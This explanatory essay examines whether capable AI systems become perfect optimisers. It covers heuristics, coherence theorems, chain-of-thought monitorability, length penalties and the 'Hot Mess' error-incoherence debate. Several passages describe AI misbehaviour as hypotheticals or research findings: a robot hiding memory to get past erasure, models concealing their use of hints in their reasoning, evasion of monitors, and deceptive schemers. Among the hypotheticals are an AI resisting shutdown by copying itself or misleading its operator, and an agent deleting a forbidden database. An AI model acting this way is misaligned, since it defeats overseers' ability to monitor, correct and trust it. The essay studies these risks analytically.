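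The commenter points out that this agent is already almost perfectly rational. Human behaviour fits the theory much less well, so humans may not lose their flaws in the same way. Self-modification can also preserve a flaw. Another commenter imagines an agent that cares only about the next hour, and keeps shifting its concern forward. It builds a successor that cares permanently about one particular hour. Ages later, the successor has taken over the universe and is still checking whether its clock is wrong. Bostrom's paperclip story involves the same kind of endless checking, but here it begins with short-sightedness. Krueger replies that an agent that cared only about its current decision would probably not build a successor at all.

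Krueger suspects that self-improvement has limits. Someone who starts at zero and keeps adding one will pass every finite number but never reach infinity. Similarly, he suggests, an agent might keep improving its reasoning without ever reaching a fundamentally different kind. He adds that random changes and competition between systems might push an AI past a limit it would not cross deliberately.

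His main argument against the thesis is that designers can choose how rational to make a system. They can make it short-sighted, give it a flawed model of the world or restrict the solutions it considers. But a system may get around such a restriction without changing its own program. A commenter recalls that a simulated robot whose memory was periodically erased stored information in the position of its arms.

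The thesis is relevant to heuristics because many of them work only in a particular context. For example, people are loyal to their friends without constantly calculating whether it benefits them. The calculation would take a lot of effort, and their friends might notice. An AI with far more computing power might be able to calculate its advantage every time and have less use for the habit. Some safety researchers therefore expect an AI that reflects on itself to replace its separate habits with general reasoning about its goals. But even a very powerful AI will face problems it can't solve exactly, so it would still need approximations.

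### Do coherence theorems support the thesis?

Coherence theorems are another possible source of support. The best known is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which concerns choices between uncertain prospects. If an agent's preferences meet four conditions, it chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. The agent must be able to compare any two options, and its preferences must never run in a circle. The other two conditions concern how its preferences respond to changes in probability.

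The usual defence of these conditions is that an agent that breaks them can lose money. Suppose a man prefers a cherry to an apple, a banana to a cherry and an apple to a banana, and will pay a penny for each swap he likes. He starts with an apple and swaps it for a cherry, then a banana, then an apple, which leaves him with the fruit he started with and three pence less. A trader could repeat this until the man ran out of money. Krueger notes that one can take the theorem to mean that rational agents are fitter, so that competition or self-examination would tend to remove inconsistencies. He thinks the complexity of the real world makes this a fairly weak argument.

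The man loses money only if someone offers him these swaps and he keeps accepting them. He could notice the pattern and refuse the next one. Finding every inconsistency in advance would take much more work, since 1,000 options form about 166 million sets of three to check for circles. Removing every circle could easily take more computation than avoiding the occasional lost penny would justify. Bostrom makes a similar allowance for inconsistent beliefs.

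An agent can also avoid losses without being able to compare every pair of options. Suppose a woman has no preference between a job in Oslo and one in Rome, even if the Oslo job comes with a small bonus. She might give up Oslo with the bonus for Rome, then swap Rome for Oslo without the bonus, and end up worse off. She can prevent this by never accepting an option that is worse than one she has already given up, which doesn't require her to decide how Oslo compares with Rome.

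Another objection is that the theorem rules out very little behaviour. The man with the fruit may enjoy swapping enough to pay a penny each time, in which case he is maximising his utility. A commenter on Krueger's post calls the theorem "vacuous" in this setting for a similar reason. Krueger grants the point but thinks that in practice we can still recognise agents that pursue goals. The commenter accepts the thesis for advanced agents on other grounds, namely that people build goal-directed systems because they don't know how else to get AI to do what they want. But people can also build systems without goals of this kind, such as Google Maps.

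Even if the theorem showed that capable agents must have consistent preferences, it wouldn't show that they stop using heuristics, because it concerns the pattern of an agent's choices, not the procedure that produces them. A shopper can choose consistently with almost no thought by always buying the cheapest rice. If she instead carefully estimated the quality of every packet, errors in her estimates could make her choices inconsistent from one week to the next.

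### Choosing how much to approximate

Chess shows why more computing power doesn't remove the need for approximation. If each extra move multiplies the number of positions by 30, a computer a million times faster can look only about four moves further ahead. When its search stops, it still has to estimate who is winning. Leela uses its network for this estimate, so its search relies on a heuristic both to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the positions where it stops.

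A sufficiently capable system might choose a level of approximation for each problem. It could answer a routine question from memory, run a short search for a harder one, and attempt a proof when an error would be serious. Bounded optimality already allows such a program, if it has a quick way to choose among these methods.

For a system like this, "heuristic" describes the procedure it uses on a particular occasion, not a permanent limit on how it thinks. Leela's network alone makes one pass through its layers, however important the move is. The full program uses the same network but can search for longer. Someone who had only seen it play with almost no search would know that it prefers quiet moves, but with more time it might find the sacrifice.

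## Is a heuristic system easier to predict than an optimiser?

A player surprised by one of Leela's sacrifices could still have predicted that the program would win. Predicting a system's next action is a different task from predicting the final result, and one can be hard while the other is easy for the same system.

### Moves and results

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) distinguish between predicting a system's plans and predicting the outcome. They argue that some critics of the AI risk argument confuse the two when they claim that superintelligent systems would be inherently unpredictable, so nobody can say anything useful about what they would do. A weak player facing a chess program with enormous computing power can't predict its next move because it plays so much better than he does, but for the same reason he can be very confident that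 it will win.

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why the moves have to be hard to predict. Anyone who knew where the chess computer Deep Blue would move in every position could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the same moves. Programmers who want a program to play better than they do must therefore give up the ability to work out its exact moves in their heads. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer. An editor once rejected his attempt at a story about greatly amplified intelligence, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

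The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the term *Vingean uncertainty* for what happens when a program gets stronger and an observer becomes less sure of its actions but more sure of their result. He illustrates it by comparing the chess computer Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary program that picks its moves at random using the observer's own probabilities for Deep Blue's moves. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and the observer has no idea which one it will choose, so she gives each a probability of 5 per cent. Her forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, yet she expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. She can hold both expectations only because she can't calculate how the moves will fit together over a whole game. If Deep Blue makes a move that she thought was bad, she concludes that she missed something, but she would take the same move by RandomBlue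 to be a blunder.

Her confidence in the result depends on knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win and that it is much stronger than its opponent. If two equally strong programs play each other, she may be unable to predict the moves or the winner. She also relies on knowing what the program can affect. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but he knows that it won't knock the board over. An AI that acts in the wider world has many more options, so someone could correctly predict that it will reach its goal without foreseeing the side effects.

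In a very simple game, even a perfect player's moves are predictable. Anyone who has mastered noughts and crosses knows that a perfect opponent will block a threatened line unless it can win at once.

An observer can sometimes predict part of a system's behaviour without knowing its final goal. Yudkowsky imagines finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the aliens wanted it for. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the same of instrumental convergence, arguing that people can expect a highly capable AI to gather resources and protect itself even if they can't forecast its plans. These are broad classes of strategy, just as a chess program's win covers a huge number of possible final positions. Predicting such an outcome doesn't make it safer, just as knowing that he will lose doesn't help a weak chess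 player avoid losing.

### A rule that stops working

A heuristic system's moves may be easier to predict than their results. Suppose a delivery van can take a motorway, which takes 20 minutes plus any delay, or a back road, which always takes 35. One van always takes the motorway. Another checks the delay before leaving and takes the faster road. During training, the delay never exceeds 10 minutes, so both vans take the motorway every day. If an accident then adds an hour, the first van still takes the motorway and needs at least 80 minutes, while the second takes the back road and needs 35.

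| Delay on the motorway | Van that always takes the motorway | Van that takes the faster road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 80 minutes | 35 minutes |

Someone who knows the first van's rule can predict its route on any day, but she needs a traffic report to predict when it will arrive. She needs the report to predict the second van's route, but even without it she can promise the customer that the van's journey will take no more than 35 minutes.

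People who study a trained AI system usually know neither its rules nor its exact goal, only how it has behaved so far. An observer who had watched the first van take the motorway a thousand times couldn't tell whether it always takes the motorway or follows whichever road has the most lorries. The two rules may give different routes after the accident. An optimiser poses the same problem, because a van that minimises the number of turns might have made the same thousand trips as one that minimises time. A heuristic system is therefore easier to predict than an optimiser if the observer knows its rules, or if conditions stay close to those she has already seen. In unfamiliar conditions, a strong optimiser's result is easier to predict if she knows its goal.

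Language models can learn rules that fail in this way. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) warns that a model may do well on a test of whether one sentence follows from another just by relying on the words the two share. Once researchers remove that pattern from the test, the model may do no better than guessing.

*Side effects of length penalty in RL* (Feron and a co-author, 2026) describes a newer case. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, was trained on mathematics problems with a higher reward for shorter correct answers. Its accuracy on competition mathematics held up. It was then asked to count the spelling errors in a text of about 2,500 tokens that contained one misspelled word, "independant". Before the training, the model checked the text word by word and was right 94 per cent of the time. Afterwards it was right 84 per cent of the time, and in half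 of its wrong answers it had considered whole paragraphs at once and found no errors. The drop is probably real, but with about 100 attempts per model it is not certain. When told to work step by step, the model went back to checking every word. Testing it only on mathematics would not have revealed the problem.

### Biases that nobody has catalogued

The LessWrong post *Biased AI heuristics* considers a very capable AI that relies on a huge number of heuristics. People understand human biases fairly well, and they can reason about an idealised agent from its goal. An AI whose biases differ from human ones fits neither case, so people may be much worse at predicting or controlling it.

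The post's example is an AI that changes its mind too quickly. Suppose new evidence should raise its estimate from 50 to 60 per cent, but it goes to 70. If it always moves twice as far as it should, anyone who has noticed this can halve the change. But it might overreact to medical evidence, underreact to financial evidence, and treat a written report differently from a measurement. An observer would then need a separate correction for every combination, including ones she has never seen. She could not correct for errors that varied at random between attempts, so the consistency of a model's errors also matters.

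In the replies, one reader objected that heuristics exist because ideal behaviour is too hard to compute. If a heuristic is easier for the AI to compute, perhaps it is also easier for someone else to predict. This is a good point about any single rule that people have identified. A tester can also try 100 times as many cases with the same amount of computation if the system uses a hundredth as much for each, but she still has to think of the right cases. And a system can combine many simple rules in a way that no person could follow unaided, as Llama3-8B does when it uses hundreds of neurons to complete a subtraction.

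Another reader pointed out that people function well despite their biases. The post's author agreed that the AI might too, but worried that the harder an AI's decisions are to predict, the harder it is to make sure it behaves well. Building in human heuristics might not solve this, because the AI could learn others in training or remove the human ones.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge where language models will succeed. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) uses 19,000 examples, across 79 tasks, of people seeing a model get a question right or wrong and then judging where else it might succeed. People generalised consistently enough for software to predict their judgements, but the models didn't always match these expectations. When mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker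 ones on the questions people chose to give them.

Such expectations are reasonable for people. Someone who can solve a difficult equation can nearly always add two small numbers, so we don't check her addition. In a model, the two skills may not be connected this way, and its success on the equation can make people trust it too much. The study covers models from 2024 or earlier, and it measured how well people could predict correct answers, not the choices a model makes when it acts on its own.

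### What shorter reasoning leaves out

People can get around some of these difficulties by reading what a model writes while it reasons, known as its chain of thought. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defined monitorability as the ability of a monitor, which may be another AI model, to predict properties of interest about a system's behaviour, such as whether the system relied on a hint. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) measured two components of monitorability. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the reasoning contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. A proof in clear English with half the steps missing would be legible but have poor coverage. The paper found that several leading models of the time were highly monitorable.

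OpenAI tested models including GPT-5 Thinking in 24 environments and found that longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Monitoring the reasoning worked much better than monitoring only the model's actions and answers. Developers who shorten reasoning to save computation may therefore lose useful evidence. But much of a model's reasoning can be repetition, and cutting that doesn't necessarily hide anything.

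A length penalty is the most direct way to shorten reasoning. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, gave wrong answers a reward of 0 and correct answers a reward of

reward = 1 − *α* × *f*(length)

Here *α* sets the strength of the penalty, and *f* rises from 0 to 1 as an answer gets longer compared with other correct answers to the same question. If *α* is 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.95, and one a standard deviation longer scores about 0.85. At this setting, the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen used 83 per cent fewer tokens on school-level mathematics and 27 per cent fewer on the AIME competition. The original model wrote more than a page on 1 + 1, so some of the reduction clearly came from cutting unnecessary text.

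Feron and a co-author used the same kind of penalty to study whether shorter reasoning is less honest about its basis. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a model switched to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning gave the hint as a reason. Stronger penalties made this more common in all three models (Qwen3-4B, Nemotron-Nano-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B). In Qwen3-4B with the strongest penalty, about 59 per cent of the increase remained after they allowed for the shorter answers.

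This contradicts an earlier result by Arora and Zanette, who searched the reasoning for words such as "professor". A model can mention the professor and then write that it will think for itself, which counts as a mention but not as an admission. Feron and the co-author reproduced most of the earlier figures when they counted mentions and put the hint in a similar place, so the disagreement is largely about what to measure. They have no convincing explanation for their result, and they tested only small models.

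They also found a case where the written reasoning did not help predict the model's mistake. They asked Qwen3-4B to move one function out of a block of code and return the complete code. After training with a length penalty, the model often made the change correctly but left out later parts of the code that didn't need editing. When the researchers rearranged the code so that a later part did need editing, its performance recovered. The model had skipped only the routine copying, and another language model could not detect from its reasoning that it would do so.

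Sometimes a length penalty makes reasoning unreadable. In *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) had models keep track of a series of coin flips. Under a length penalty, the models began to reason in abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with confidence. Other rewards left the reasoning readable. They suggest that training damages legibility when the text it rewards can't describe the computation the task requires. This would account for both kinds of result. A model can leave out a tenth repetition of the same sum and still explain its answer, but if it has to record every flip, a tight limit leaves room only for shorthand.

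Comparisons between existing models also suggest a trade-off. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which weaker models tried to finish a task using part of a stronger model's reasoning. Across 85,000 reasoning traces from 12 models, those from the best-performing and most efficient models helped the weaker models least. But the 12 models differ in many ways besides efficiency, and a weak model may struggle with text that a person could follow.

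Legibility depends on more than efficiency. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Anthropic's Claude models were more legible. Training for correct answers can even make reasoning easier to monitor. In two of OpenAI's large training runs, monitorability rose at first and did not fall much later. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) found that such early gains depend strongly on the training data, so developers can't count on them.

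### Reasoning without words

A model can also save computation by doing more of its reasoning before it writes anything. An ordinary language model writes a token after each pass through its layers. A looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, passes information through the same block of layers several times before writing. Kahn (2026), in a *Fortune* article about OpenAI's Astra model, cites studies in which such models matched ordinary ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Some of the reasoning happens in the repeated passes, which leave no text for anyone to read.

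OpenAI uses this design in part of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the design's use so that people could still read the model's reasoning. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read how a model reached its decisions.

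OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reported the decrease at most output lengths, so shorter answers alone are unlikely to explain it. The overview did not attribute the decrease to recurrent depth, and Pachocki had written that monitoring might get harder for reasons unrelated to changes in architecture. The findings rest largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. In OpenAI's wider evaluations, Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can therefore behave better on average while its reasoning gives people less warning of when it will misbehave.

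Developers can recover some monitorability by using more computation. In its 2025 tests, OpenAI found that a smaller model reasoning for longer could nearly match a larger model reasoning briefly, and was easier to monitor. It calls the extra computation a "monitorability tax". Asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done also helped, particularly when its original reasoning was short, though OpenAI had tried only a few kinds of question. Both methods use up some of the computation that short reasoning saves, so a developer who considers only computing costs has little reason to use them.

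## Do capable models fail consistently or erratically?

Whether a model's errors are consistent affects how well people can correct for them. It also matters for the argument about AI risk, because an AI with a stable unwanted goal should repeatedly go wrong in the same direction, while a confused AI might go wrong differently each time. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as models reason for longer and grow larger.

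### The hot mess theory

The idea comes from an essay by Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher who also worked on the later paper. He doubted that a superintelligent AI would pursue a single goal with perfect consistency, arguing that acting only to maximise a utility function is a very strong constraint on behaviour and should be harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. He suggested that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, and called this the hot mess theory of intelligence.

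He supported it with a small survey. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and human institutions, with 60 entries in total. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. He didn't tell them what he expected to find. Among living creatures, AI models and organisations alike, the entries that were ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. But the people who ranked coherence disagreed widely with one another.

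RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, called it unserious for Hägele and colleagues to present this survey alongside their own experiments. A reader of his LessWrong post added that the survey conflated how well one fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour with how far the entity undermined itself. Such a function explains a thermostat well because the thermostat has one simple goal, but it explains Google badly because Google has thousands of projects, even if its staff work together smoothly. The survey may therefore show only that intelligent agents have more complicated goals.

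### Splitting error into bias and variance

The 2026 experiments replace opinions with a calculation:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance / error

A model's error splits into bias and variance as a forecasting rule's does, except that the variation comes from one model answering the same question many times instead of from different samples of data. Bias is the gap between its average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error due to variance.

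Suppose a multiple-choice question has four options and the right answer is A. The table shows five models that each answer it ten times.

| Answers in ten attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0% |
| A once, B nine times | 1.80 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| A five times, B five times | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
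| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

These numbers come from writing 1 for the option the model picks and 0 for the others, then adding up the squared differences from the correct pattern, which has a 1 for A. This gives an error of 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. In the third row, the average answer is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Both are 0.5 away from the correct value, so bias² is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The average error is 1, so the variance is the remaining 0.5.

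The model in the last row is the most accurate but has the highest error-incoherence, because its one mistake differs from its usual answer. When a model's wrong answers are all the same, its error-incoherence on a question equals the share of attempts it gets right. The model in the first row scores zero because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

The researchers add up the variance across a set of questions and divide it by the total error. A model that always gets nine questions right and always gets the tenth wrong scores zero. Their main results use a version based on logarithms of probabilities, but they report similar patterns with the squared version.

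Error-incoherence doesn't measure how much a system relies on heuristics. A van that always takes the motorway makes the same mistake whenever there is an accident, so its errors are all bias. A program that searched carefully but reached a different answer on each run would make errors that were mostly variance.

### What the researchers tested

In summer 2025, Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which have up to 32 billion parameters. They also ran some of the tests on Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times. They found that the averages across all questions stabilized after about 30 attempts, though the figures for a single question might not.

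Two of the tests, GPQA and the general-knowledge exam MMLU, were multiple choice. For each question, the researchers used ten prompts, each with a different set of example questions, and ran each prompt three times, so the variance includes both sensitivity to the examples and chance in the model's output. The researchers let the commercial models give a probability for each option instead of choosing one, so the answers could reflect uncertainty.

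The third test was SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming tasks. A model works on the code in a series of actions, and automatic tests check the result. The researchers recorded which of these tests each attempt passed. A test that the model passed on some attempts and failed on others added to the variance, and one that it failed every time added only to the bias.

The researchers also asked models questions about AI safety, such as whether they would accept being disconnected. Some questions were multiple choice and others were open-ended. The researchers converted each open-ended answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how much the lists differed. They could calculate only variance for these answers, because the questions have no single correct answer to compare them with.

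In the last experiment, the researchers trained their own small models to imitate an optimiser. The optimiser starts at a random point on a mathematical surface shaped like a long, narrow valley and takes short steps towards the lowest point. The models, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict its next step. The researchers then let each model take 2,048 steps on its own from each of 4,096 starting points and measured where it ended up. The models always took the step with the highest predicted probability, so the variance came from the different starting points and not from repeated attempts at one task.

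### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. It also rose with the number of actions on SWE-bench and the number of steps in the optimiser experiment. Among the Qwen3 models on GPQA, it rose at almost the same rate regardless of model size, although the larger models were more accurate. On SWE-bench, o4-mini's error-incoherence started higher than the other models' but rose more slowly, while o3-mini's started lowest and rose fastest.

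Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. The researchers therefore compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into two groups at the median length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was much higher among the longer attempts. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the attempts by number of actions.

This rules out the simplest explanation, but a question can still affect its long and short attempts differently. Suppose a short argument can support only one answer to a question, while longer, more roundabout arguments can support three. Any model's short attempts will then mostly agree, and its long ones will vary. That variation would come from the question and would not show that long reasoning makes a model less stable. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question can't separate these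 two explanations, because the model itself determined the length of each attempt.

### Mixed results for larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long Qwen3-32B reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate overall, and their errors on the easiest questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. GPQA gave a similar result. RobertM points out that in the Gemma 3 family, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups and rose only slightly in the hardest. Llama 3 showed no upward trend on MMLU, even on the hardest questions.

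A rise like this can happen because a model has improved. If a model goes from one right answer in ten to five in ten, as in the second and third rows of the table, its error falls from 1.8 to 1, but its error-incoherence rises from 10 to 50 per cent because its answers are no longer consistently wrong and so vary more. In the experiment, bias and variance both tended to shrink as models grew, and on the hardest MMLU questions bias shrank faster.

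The optimiser experiment gave a clearer trend. As models got larger, they ended much closer to the lowest point on average, but the scatter of their end points shrank more slowly. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the models learned the correct objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. RobertM objects that bias in this experiment comes from a lack of ability. A small model stalls far from the lowest point, which counts as bias even though the model doesn't prefer any other point. The experiment therefore shows how imitation improves with size, but provides little evidence about whether a large model would settle on a wrong goal.

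RobertM also accuses the paper of selective emphasis. The abstract says that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings", but he reads most of the experiments as showing no change or an improvement. One of the researchers replied that this depends on how much weight each experiment gets, since two of the three results on intelligence and size clearly point towards more incoherence. But those two come from the survey of opinions and the optimiser experiment, and only the third tested working language models. The paper's accompanying blog post now describes the relationship as inconsistent, which fits the results better.

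### Reasoning budgets and averaging

Users can set how much reasoning commercial models do. Larger reasoning budgets made the models more accurate on GPQA and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This seems to conflict with the main finding that attempts that happened to be longer were much less consistent.

The two results are compatible if unusually long reasoning is often a sign that a model has already gone wrong. A larger budget wouldn't itself make the model go wrong, and Hägele and colleagues suggest that it gives the model more room to notice and correct its errors. They couldn't check this in the commercial models, because the companies haven't published how the budgets work. In Qwen3, they counted how often the model wrote "Wait", as a rough sign of self-correction, and found no clear relationship with error-incoherence on GPQA.

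Averaging several answers had a larger effect. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in batches of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, as statistical theory predicts, and bias stayed the same. The model in the example that picks A and B equally often has a bias² of 0.5 and a variance of 0.5. If we average ten of its answers, the variance falls to 0.05 and error-incoherence falls from 50 to 9 per cent. The total error falls from 1 to 0.55, and averaging more answers can't bring it below 0.5 because the bias remains.

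Averaging over several runs works for exam questions but not for many real tasks. An agent that has deleted a customer's files can't undo the deletion by averaging that run with nine others in which it left them alone. Hägele and colleagues think this is one reason to expect erratic failures in long tasks, since small variations build up unless something corrects them.

### What does "incoherence" mean?

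The harshest criticism was of the word "incoherent". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or works against its own aims. RobertM argues that the paper defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance, then draws conclusions that rely on the ordinary meaning. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. It would almost never make an error, but its errors would be at least 99.9 per cent incoherent by this measure. He sees no reason why such a model couldn't steadily pursue goals that conflict with his interests.

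In the comments, one of the researchers accepted much of this and said that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name. The researcher listed two other kinds of coherence that the paper doesn't measure: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single attempt resemble each other. The researcher also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team later revised the blog post, and the paper now uses the term "error-incoherence".

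A second, longer reply defended the research. It argued that AI companies work hard to reduce the number of errors but put no meaningful pressure on how those errors divide into bias and variance, so success at increasingly long tasks doesn't settle how a model will fail when it does. It also argued that RobertM's imaginary model would be good news, because if the model did pursue an unwanted goal, it would be unlikely to pursue the same one in every copy or for long.

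That would help against harms that need many copies to cooperate over months, but much less against harms that a single action can cause. If a model does something disastrous in one out of 10,000 attempts and a company runs it a million times, about 100 runs will end in disaster, whether or not the failures have anything in common.

The two sides also disagreed about a theoretical argument in the paper. A language model produces text one step at a time, with each step depending on what came before, which makes it what mathematicians call a dynamical system. Hägele and colleagues observe that only a tiny fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimise one fixed objective, so nobody should expect an AI to become an optimiser without considerable effort. RobertM answered, using a passage written by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training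 produces them. The second reply accepts this and says that every useful property takes work. If so, the argument gives no reason to think that training will produce a reliable optimiser later than it produces the right goal.

Another commenter pointed out that varying one's behaviour is sometimes the best strategy. A good rock-paper-scissors player is unpredictable on purpose, and a novelist may want a model that suggests something new each time. High variance in a negotiation or a cyberattack could therefore be a sign of skill. This doesn't affect the exam results, because each exam question has one right answer.

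### Different failures in one number

Error-incoherence also combines failures that have different causes. Suppose a company tells an AI agent not to touch its customer database. Two hundred steps later, the agent deletes part of it because, after everything it has read since, it no longer gives the instruction enough weight. A second agent deletes the same data because it never received the instruction and didn't check what the database was for, although it could have found out with one command. A third knows about the instruction, weighs it against an order to free up disk space, and makes the wrong choice.

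Each failure needs a different remedy. Repeating the instruction just before the risky step should help the first agent, and training it to investigate before deleting anything should help the second. Neither would do much for the third, whose priorities need correcting. Developers could test the first two remedies on recorded failures and count how many they prevent.

Any of the three agents could fail on every attempt or only on some. An agent that never checks what a database is for will make the same mistake each time, so its error will count as bias even though it has no unwanted goal. High bias alone therefore doesn't show that a system has goals of its own.

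### Stable unwanted goals

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power station but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Some of their evidence counts against stable goals in the models they tested. When they repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, it switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. A model with a stable goal of staying in operation, and no reason to hide it, would have answered more consistently. However, they chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set, and it shows what the model writes about disconnection, not what it would do.

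One commenter on RobertM's post gives a reason to take the general result seriously. An AI with strong general planning ability and the wrong objective would usually know the best way to serve that objective and would have no reason to choose at random, so its failures should be consistent. Erratic failures are therefore a sign that an AI is not like this. The commenter also doubts that an AI that picked a new objective at random on each run would be very effective, because an AI that lost track of its objective between runs might also lose track of it from one day to the next. Even so, the commenter thinks a fair summary of the paper would call it "extremely weak evidence" about much more capable systems.

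The choice of tasks is a further limit. Exam questions and programming tests have clear right answers, and the researchers believe that the training of these models had not rewarded anything very different from those answers. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = departure from the training objective + departure of the training objective from what people wanted

Hägele and colleagues' results mainly concern the first part. They expect the second part to dominate as models become more capable in tasks where the training objective is badly chosen. For example, a company that wants satisfied customers might train a call-centre AI to keep calls short. A weak model would sometimes end calls early and sometimes ramble, while a strong one would learn to get rid of callers quickly every time. This is why Hägele and colleagues want more research on badly specified goals and on reward hacking, in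 which a model earns a high score in a way its developers didn't intend.

This kind of measurement could also miss a stable goal. RobertM complains that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers, AIs that behave well during testing so that they can pursue other goals later. According to the second reply, a schemer fits the framework because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people don't want. That is true of the eventual outcome, but until the schemer acts, its only visible errors are ordinary mistakes, which could be as erratic as any other AI's.

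The score also depends on what the researcher records. An AI whose goal is to avoid being switched off might stay running by copying itself to another computer on one attempt, misleading its operator on the next, and arguing for more time on the third. Its behaviour looks erratic if the researcher records the method, but perfectly consistent if she records only whether it is still running at the end. Hägele and colleagues measured variance in the answers and test results that their benchmarks define, and they say that extracting hidden goals remains a task for other research.

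An AI that really was a hot mess might still harm people. The reassuring conclusion seems to assume that a stronger agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently, a premise one reader sets out in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2023 essay. The survey's rankings count against this premise, because participants judged humans to be less coherent than simpler animals, and humans have still driven many of those animals to extinction, often without intending to.

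## Does the instrumental-convergence argument need a perfect optimiser?

Humans displaced other species because the land was useful to them, and they didn't need to be perfectly rational to do it. The instrumental-convergence thesis makes a similar claim about AI, so it isn't obvious that it requires perfect optimisation. Some versions require much more of an agent than others, and the mathematical proofs rely on stronger assumptions than the informal arguments.

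### Three claims of increasing strength

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, by default, have incentives to protect themselves and acquire resources. Bostrom refined this into the instrumental convergence thesis in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's definition contains an inference from the claim that some means would help with a wide range of goals to the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims and adds a third, which the argument for catastrophe needs.

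| Claim | What has to be true of the agent |
|---|---|
| Some means, such as money or staying in operation, would help with many different goals | Nothing, because the claim is about goals and situations |
| Many capable agents are likely to pursue those means | It recognises that the means are useful, can get them, and has no stronger reason to leave them alone |
| Many capable agents are likely to pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently | It also wants more than it could get while people stay in charge, and doesn't care enough about people to hold back |

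Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Most people want some money, few would do serious harm to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Evidence for one claim in the table is therefore not enough to establish the next.

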